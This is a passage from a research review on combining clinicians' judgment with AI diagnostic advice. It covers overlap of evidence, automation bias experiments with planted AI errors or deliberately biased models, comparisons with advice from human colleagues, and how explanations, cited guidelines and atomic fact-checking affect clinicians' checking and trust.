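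The table gives three cases computed from the framework's formulas. All three assume that what is known about patients in general is as informative as the clinician's own evidence. The AI's strength is expressed as a multiple of the clinician's.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Assisted clinician is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI strength below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
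| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

Below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. At intermediate levels, a weak AI does harm, and complementarity appears only once the AI's new information outweighs the double counting. Above a second cut-off, complementarity is impossible at any strength. That cut-off is

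1/2 + *τ*<sub>H</sub> / 2(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>),

where *τ*<sub>H</sub> is the precision of the clinician's evidence and *τ*<sub>0</sub> is the precision of the general knowledge. With the two equal, as in the table, it is 75%.

In all three rows, the AI alone eventually performs best. According to the framework, this is unavoidable as AI improves unless clinicians get better at using it. A clinician who allowed for the overlap correctly would do at least as well as the AI, however strong it became. The overlap stays roughly constant while an AI learns more from the same kinds of data, but a new sensor would change it, as would a clinician who starts looking for different things.

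The model also assumes that clinicians give the AI's output its full weight. An experiment with radiologists found something different.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for a correct answer.

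Most participants saw each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare each radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI.

The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' unaided judgments and the AI's output scored 0.88, so the radiologists did know something useful that the AI did not. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists hadn't ignored the advice, because the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. (The experts who set the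 standard had also seen the history, which may have favoured radiologists who saw it.)

The average combines two opposite effects, since the advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own and also gave it too little weight. On the log-odds scale, where evidence adds up, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. A perfect user would give both a weight of 1, after removing the overlap between them.

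The two mistakes can partly cancel out. With these weights, the physician in the blood-test example would estimate about 63%, below the correct 73% and well below 91%. Underweighting alone wastes information, but it can't make a decision worse, because the clinician's estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap, however, can move the estimate in the wrong direction.

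Suppose the AI's private pattern had counted against pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The pattern and the blood test together would still double the original odds, so the AI's output would seem to support pneumonia. The physician should go down from 47% to 31%, because the only new evidence is the pattern, which counts against pneumonia. A physician with the radiologists' weights would instead go up to 52%.

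The researchers estimate that the radiologists' way of using the AI's advice pointed them in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In these, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, where the direction was right and there was no risk of overshooting, it reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining half, where they could overshoot, it increased the error by 0.032. These effects almost cancel, so the average showed no benefit.

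Agarwal and colleagues conclude that cases should mostly go to either a radiologist or the AI (deferral), not to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This conclusion depends on how the radiologists used the advice. The researchers calculate that many more cases would go to assisted radiologists if they combined the evidence correctly. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and knew that it used only the X-ray. Knowing this source of overlap with their own evidence was not enough for them to combine the two correctly, though they could not see which features of the image had produced each probability. The study leaves open whether longer training would help and whether the conclusion applies to generative AI.

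### Measuring unused information

A hospital could try to find out in advance whether a model would add anything to its clinicians' decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose doing this from recorded decisions. They calculate the best score anyone could reach using both the clinicians' decisions and the model's output, then subtract the best score reachable from the clinicians' decisions alone. The idea is that any information clinicians used will show up in how their decisions vary, so the model can add only information they lacked or failed to use.

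They tested this on chest X-rays, comparing five image models with radiologists' written reports at predicting the results of two blood tests that indicate heart strain or damage. Every model provided information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The blood test results don't depend on how anybody read the X-ray, as a panel's opinion would. But the radiologists hadn't written their reports to predict these tests, so they may have noticed some of what the models added and left it out.

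The measure also sets an upper limit, and people may fall far short of it. When the same researchers analysed an experiment on spotting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI made good use of flickering faces as a clue, while people used them poorly. Seeing the AI's prediction closed only part of that gap.

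The 2025 paper also tests whether the measure predicts how much a model will help. The researchers gave 421 people one of two equally accurate models for estimating house prices. One model used two features whose meaning the researchers had disguised from the participants, so it had more new information to offer them. It reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points, nearly the same as the other model's 6.0. When the display also highlighted where this model had information that people lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for a standard explanation. The model's new information seems to have helped more when people could see where it was.

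### No free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two opinions on a yes-or-no question, such as averaging their probabilities, will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of the two. This holds even if both sides are perfectly calibrated. The only exception is a rule that follows the same side every time, except perhaps when the other side is completely certain.

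An invented group of 100 patients shows how this can happen.

| Clinician's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 | 60% |

The clinician and the AI are both calibrated. The clinician estimates a 60% chance of pneumonia for 25 patients, 15 of whom have it, and a 20% chance for the other 75, 15 of whom have it. The same figures hold for the AI. With a cut-off of 50%, each is right for 75 patients. Averaging their estimates gives the wrong answer whenever the two differ and whenever both are 60%, so it is right for only 60 patients.

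Yet someone who knew the table could get all 100 right by diagnosing pneumonia exactly when the clinician and the AI disagree. The pattern is contrived, but it shows that a calibrated estimate can still miss useful information. The clinician's 60% is correct across all the patients who receive it, but badly wrong once the AI's answer is known.

The theorem does not apply when one side is certain, because no further information can change a probability that is truly 0% or 100%. The broken leg is an example, and it supports letting one side normally decide while the other steps in only for obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough for a guarantee. The theorem also does not apply when the two sides make independent errors, but a clinician and an AI looking at the same X-ray may not do so. The most practical way around the theorem is to record the clinician's answer, the AI's answer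 and the outcome for each case, and to learn from past cases when each side is right.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also covers only the case where each side contributes a single number. A clinician and a system can exchange more information if they give reasons or revise their estimates in response to each other.

### When people and models make the same errors

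Hospitals often lack such records for a new model. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing exactly how closely its answers track the truth. They show that there is a safe way to use the AI if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that its estimates tend to be too low where the person's are too high.

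If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain in squared error requires

*γ* < *δs*.

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, and *s* is the fraction of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The more errors the AI and the person share, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be.

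Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts designed to make the models reason differently from people, for instance by arguing against the obvious answer. Only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task changed the correlation from positive to negative.

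Neither task was medical. People and models that forecast world events probably rely on much of the same public information, while a clinician has examined the patient, so the clinician's and the AI's errors in diagnosis may coincide less. Even if their errors are positively correlated, a hospital can benefit from any new information the AI has, provided the hospital knows how the clinician's and the AI's answers relate to each other and to the outcome.

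Byun and Wilder, like the Bayesian framework, suggest training models to supply what people miss. To train a diagnostic model this way, developers would need to know what clinicians had concluded without it and what turned out to be wrong with the patients.

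## What wrong advice does to clinicians

New information from an AI helps a patient only if the clinician accepts it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Several research groups have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice to test how well they reject it.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is whether the final decision follows its advice. A physician relies on an X-ray model without trusting it if she tells colleagues that it is poor but still starts antibiotics whenever it reports pneumonia. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) found something similar among radiologists, who rated advice lower when it was labelled "AI" but relied on it no less.

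If a model diagnoses pneumonia in two patients, a physician relies on it appropriately by accepting the diagnosis for the patient who has pneumonia and rejecting it for the one whose hazy patch is an old scar. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures how often physicians did each. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

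People can come to rely on advice more without relying on it more appropriately. When the physicians in that study judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted right advice more often than when they did not (77% against 34%), but they also resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%).

Suppose the physician treating the breathless woman notices her swollen ankles and correctly suspects heart failure, but stops considering it after the X-ray model reports a 90% probability of pneumonia. This is automation bias. It would also be automation bias if the physician had seen the 90% first and never thought of heart failure. If the physician were instead sure she had pneumonia and dismissed a system's correct suggestion of a blood clot, that would be self-anchoring.

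Telling clinicians to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias but increase self-anchoring. An experiment that tests only wrong advice would miss any increase in self-anchoring, which can be the larger problem. In the seven diagnostic studies discussed earlier, clinicians lost more correct decisions by rejecting right advice than by giving up their own right answers.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

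*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

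*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never received.

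The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out a score that covers the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each alternative, and sensible next steps. Physicians with access to the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with access to the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

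The unadjusted gap was 11.6 points across six vignettes, three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the gap there was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded the physicians' performance by inducing automation bias. But no group in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show how much harm the errors did. If the physicians would have scored 85% by themselves, the whole gap was harm, but if they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did them no harm on average and the gap came from the help the other group received. Their unaided score may have been anywhere between the two. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

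A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again put errors into three of six recommendations. Some of its 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9).

### Biased models and an unaided baseline

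*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, did include a baseline without AI. It tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states on vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient's cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. They were 73.0% accurate on two vignettes without AI.

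The clinicians then saw six vignettes with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The standard model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5). Both changes are relative to unaided work, so the clinicians did worse with the biased models than with no AI.

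The Hospitalist reports that the fall was mainly in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased models mostly led clinicians to diagnose illnesses that the patients didn't have. The breathless woman could receive a treatment she didn't need and wait longer for doctors to find the real cause.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. With a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density of older patients. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point improvement over having no heatmap could easily be due to chance (−2.7 to 7.2).

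These figures give a rough estimate of how much biased advice would cancel out the AI's benefit. Without heatmaps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 points balance when about 20% of predictions are biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). If the share were lower, these clinicians would on average be more accurate with the AI than without it, but that average would hide a serious problem if the biased predictions all concerned patients over 80.

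### Sixty patients with false labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether clinicians discover an AI's mistakes from what happens to their patients. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

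Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
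|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the false labels look true. At the average rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would recover, only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

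Sixty patients also provide fairly weak evidence about the labels. A physician who followed the average rates would have treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and chance alone often produces a difference of 15 percentage points between groups of that size. A physician who had good reason to trust the AI at the start could reasonably still believe after the first experiment that the labels were informative.

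The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway, but still rated a useless drug as moderately effective. The false labels don't fully explain this, since people often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it, but they did make the drug seem better for one group than for the other.

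The physicians' trust in the AI did not explain which of them were misled. At the end of the first experiment, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither their individual ratings nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how they gave out the drug. A hospital might therefore learn very little from surveying its staff to find out who is likely to rely too much on a system.

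The task was very different from ordinary practice, because participants had no patient histories and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. They also reported their own professions. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. Their earlier study with members of the public found the same pattern without attributing the classification to an AI, which makes it doubtful that the label "AI" was responsible.

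### How far experience protects

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

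A newer experiment on skin disease had more favourable results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted the AI's mistakes much better than medical students did. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, incorrect assistance did not lead the clinicians into error.

The wider literature partly supports both findings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. The same confidence may also make people harder to correct when they are wrong.

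### Accuracy and complementary errors

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) dispute the usual interpretation of these experiments. They argue that wrong information from a human consultant does the same harm, so the harm alone doesn't show that AI is special. In their view, the right response to an adviser depends on whether the clinician or the adviser is more accurate and on whether their errors complement each other. These two conditions give four cases, shown here with hypothetical examples.

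| More accurate | Errors | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | coincide | A model grades eye photographs better than a general practitioner and fails only on blurred ones, which the practitioner also misreads. | Follow the AI. |
| AI | complement | An X-ray model detects pneumonia better than an emergency physician but mistakes old scars for infection, and the physician has the earlier X-rays. | Follow the AI except when an earlier X-ray shows the same patch. |
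| Clinician | coincide | A symptom checker misses the same rare diseases as a specialist and makes further mistakes of its own. | Keep the specialist's answer. |
| Clinician | complement | A fracture detector is worse than a radiologist overall but finds thin rib fractures that the radiologist overlooks. | Keep the radiologist's answer but look again at any rib the detector marks. |

Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the clinician is wrong about 20 patients in 100 and the AI about 10. If the AI's 10 errors are all among the clinician's 20, the AI is right whenever the two disagree, so overriding it would always be a mistake. If none of the errors coincide, at least one of the two is always right, and a clinician who always knew which one to believe would make no errors. The AI is 90% accurate in both cases, so a clinician who knew only that figure could not tell whether overriding was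 ever worthwhile.

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the researchers planted errors in half the recommendations given to the flawed group. The trial therefore measures the effect of bad advice, but it cannot show whether consulting ChatGPT is a good idea on balance. That also depends on how often the unaltered system is wrong and whether the physician would have been wrong about the same patients.

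But the four cases can be hard to apply, since a system can belong in one row for simple patients and another for complicated ones. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 228 physicians, examined a model that generally gave good advice about sepsis but did worse on complex cases. Physicians without AI chose the best treatment for those cases only 47.1% of the time. When a system and a clinician both do poorly with the same difficult patients, they are less likely to correct each other's mistakes where help would be most valuable.

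### The same advice from a colleague

Wrong advice from humans plausibly does the same harm, because doctors were receiving wrong suggestions long before AI. General practitioners often suggest a diagnosis when they refer a patient to hospital. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that inaccurate suggestions can cause errors, and tests how referral letters that suggest a diagnosis affect medical interns.

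Doctors may also be slow to adjust to how reliable a source of suggestions has been. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, a 2012 experiment, residents were no more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after a series of correct ones.

The most direct comparison comes from Gaube and colleagues. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-ray cases with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Under both labels, participants were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians.

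This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of advice do equal harm. With only two pieces of wrong advice per person, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether some of those physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway.

Other evidence on the source of advice is mixed. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that gave only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the general question as unsettled and cites earlier research in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

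Jabbour and colleagues also gave each clinician advice from a hypothetical colleague, but only in one vignette at the end, so the study cannot show how the same person responds to both right and wrong advice from a colleague.

An experiment to settle whether the AI label matters would need to randomly assign physicians to receive no advice, advice labelled as AI, or the same advice labelled as a colleague's. If wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level by the same amount under both labels, the label would not be the cause. In some cases, physicians would also need to record an answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers could tell whether they had abandoned a correct answer or never reached one.

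Even this would not fully test the argument about human consultants, because real colleagues and real systems make different mistakes. A second experiment would have to let physicians consult either a colleague or an AI about the same patients, then count the errors each consultation corrected and introduced. None of the experiments described here did this. Gaube and colleagues came closest to the first design but deliberately kept the advice the same.

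Even if a model's wrong advice did only as much harm per consultation as a colleague's, it could affect more patients. A model that mistakes old scars for pneumonia can repeat the error in every hospital that uses it, whereas one consultant's blind spot affects that consultant's patients. Gaube and colleagues also point out that doctors can discuss a case back and forth with a colleague, which automated recommendations typically did not allow. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis of pneumonia can ask what they saw on the X-ray and whether they knew about the swollen ankles.

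## Making reasons checkable, as colleagues do

Suppose the emergency physician asks a cardiologist about the breathless woman. The cardiologist thinks she has heart failure because the veins in her neck are swollen. He mentions a study in which patients with this sign were much more likely to have heart failure, but adds that few patients in the study had a fever, as she does. He says he is about 80% sure. The physician also knows from past cases that the cardiologist rarely misses heart failure but sometimes overlooks an infection.

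The physician can check nearly all of this. She can look at the patient's neck, read the study, compare its patients with this one and allow for the cardiologist's blind spot. Checkable reasons are reasons that a clinician can verify in this way, against the patient or the medical evidence. An X-ray model that reports a 90% probability of pneumonia gives only a degree of confidence.

### What clinicians want to know

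In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2023) based their design on how clinicians check one another's suggestions. They interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians, who search the medical literature for doctors, and found that clinicians often settle questions about a suggestion by referring to published studies. Their prototype therefore showed the AI's suggestion alongside studies for and against it, without explaining the model's inner workings.

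For *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI assistant for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular answer, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The clinicians wanted to see which of the patient's measurements had produced the alarm, so they could compare these with their own judgment and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They would accept a model that was sometimes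 inaccurate if they knew why, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. Some liked the idea of seeing similar past patients, but not in an emergency, when there is no time to study them.

These are small studies of what clinicians say they want, and people can want information that doesn't improve their decisions. Later systems have nonetheless followed the direction these studies set. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) drew on authoritative medical sources to explain predictions about patients with type 2 diabetes. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows a preview of the source text for each reference.

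### Process, justification and failure record

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things, and a system can supply one without the others.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Example for the breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| Process | How did the model compute its answer? | The lower right part of the X-ray contributed most to the 90%. |
| Justification | Why is the answer right? | She has a fever and a cough, and the patch was not there last month. |
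| Failure record | When does the model tend to be wrong? | It often mistakes old scars for pneumonia. |

A process explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW were faithful, but Clancey found that the rules they quoted did not include the reasons that justified them. So even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave a doctor unable to judge whether the answer is right.

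The measurements that clinicians in Tonekaboni's study asked to see are part of how the model reached its output. A list of them can help a physician notice that the model never received the earlier X-ray, but it doesn't establish what is wrong with the patient.

### Cheaper to check than to solve

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The AI has done the slow work of finding a route, and the person can quickly reject a wrong one.

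Fok and Weld calculate what perfect checking would achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. If the person accepts every right answer, rejects every wrong one and then works out the rejected cases alone, the accuracy of the two together is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

A person who is 80% accurate would reach 82% even with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The formula assumes that the person does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest. That assumption often fails in medicine, where doctors and AI tend to make mistakes on the same difficult patients.

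Even in the maze, checking a drawn route can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another route may work when the drawn one crosses a wall. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two routes, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. A diagnosis is more like this second maze, because evidence that pneumonia fits the patient is of limited use until the physician knows how well heart failure fits her.

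Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier tests of explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without the explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The type of task could also account for some of the difference, because the five successes came from mazes and question-answering, while many of the failures involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend.

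They conclude that in most tasks, including many medical ones, an AI's answer is hard to verify, whatever explanation comes with it. For example, nothing at the bedside today can confirm a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow. But many other medical questions are hard to answer but easy to check, such as whether two of a patient's drugs interact.

### Heat maps and cited guidelines

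A heat map of the breathless patient's X-ray would mark the hazy patch, which the physician has already seen. She needs to know whether the patch is infection or fluid, and the map doesn't show that. It could expose a gross error by marking something outside the lungs, but a wrong answer often has a plausible-looking map. An odd-looking map may also lead her to reject a correct diagnosis. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not clearly protect against biased models.

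The same kind of mark works much better for a thin rib fracture. Finding the fracture among 24 ribs is slow, but once it is marked, a radiologist can check that one rib. As with the maze, an image without a mark doesn't prove that every rib is intact. So whether a heat map makes an answer checkable depends more on the question than on the technique.

A cited guideline is more useful for checking the recommended treatment. If a system recommends a drug that clears fluid and shows the passage it relies on, the physician can read in a minute whether the guideline recommends that drug for heart failure. She then has to check whether the advice fits this patient, who may also have poor kidney function or an infection. The citation also doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. The guideline can be right about heart failure, and quoted accurately, when the patient has pneumonia.

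Citations can also persuade people who don't check them carefully. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when they judged that a source supported it. The physicians in McDonald's study of computer reminders never opened the cited articles. Showing a passage on the screen makes it easier to check than an article in a drawer, but someone still has to read it.

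### Atomic fact-checking in oncology

Atomic fact-checking tries to make checking even easier by splitting a long answer into the smallest statements that a reader can check separately, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer", and linking each to a guideline. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this method, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI treatment recommendations for cancer. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Atomic fact-checking raised average trust by 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the AI transparent.

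The reported trust ratings don't show whether the clinicians made better decisions, because they don't separate trust in right recommendations from trust in wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. If the extra trust went only to right recommendations, the clinicians would have become much better at using the system. If trust rose equally for right and wrong recommendations, they would trust about 53 of the 80 right ones instead of 22, but also 13 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 5.

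The fact-checker's accuracy therefore matters a great deal, and much of the same team measured it separately in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026). A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) answers a question using passages retrieved from guidelines, then splits its answer into statements, typically about seven. For each statement, it retrieves seven passages and judges the statement true or false. It rewrites the false statements, checks them again up to three times and finally rewrites the whole answer.

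Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions. The checker caught 78% of the false statements in the set the team had used to develop it, but only 46% to 52% in the other three. It rarely rejected a true statement. On 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment, the process improved half the answers and worsened 7.5% of them.

So the procedure improves answers overall, but it is a weak guarantee for any single statement. If 10 statements in 100 were false, a checker that caught half would leave 5 false ones marked as true, and a clinician might examine those less carefully than if they were unmarked. The links are also imperfect. When the team tested a model on finding the passage most relevant to a statement, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was in its top three 92% of the time.

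Checking an answer statement by statement also can't reveal what the answer leaves out. A plan for the breathless patient could consist of seven correct statements about treating pneumonia and never mention her heart. Vladika and colleagues let the checker compare statements with the case description, which catches a wrong age or test result, but this comparison doesn't test whether the plan explains her swollen ankles.

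To settle whether the method improves decisions, a trial would give clinicians right and wrong recommendations, with and without the linked statements, and count how often they accepted each. The wrong recommendations would have to include some that the checker had passed.

### Comparing X-rays

*2-factor retrieval* is a way for physicians to check an AI's diagnosis from an image. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis alongside four other X-rays in which doctors had confirmed the same condition. The physicians then had to judge whether the new X-ray looked like the examples.

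In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from a list of 14 options. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. Each physician saw three X-rays with the retrieved examples, three with a heat map, three with only the AI's diagnosis and three without AI. The last column below weights the published results by the AI's two-thirds accuracy.

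| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

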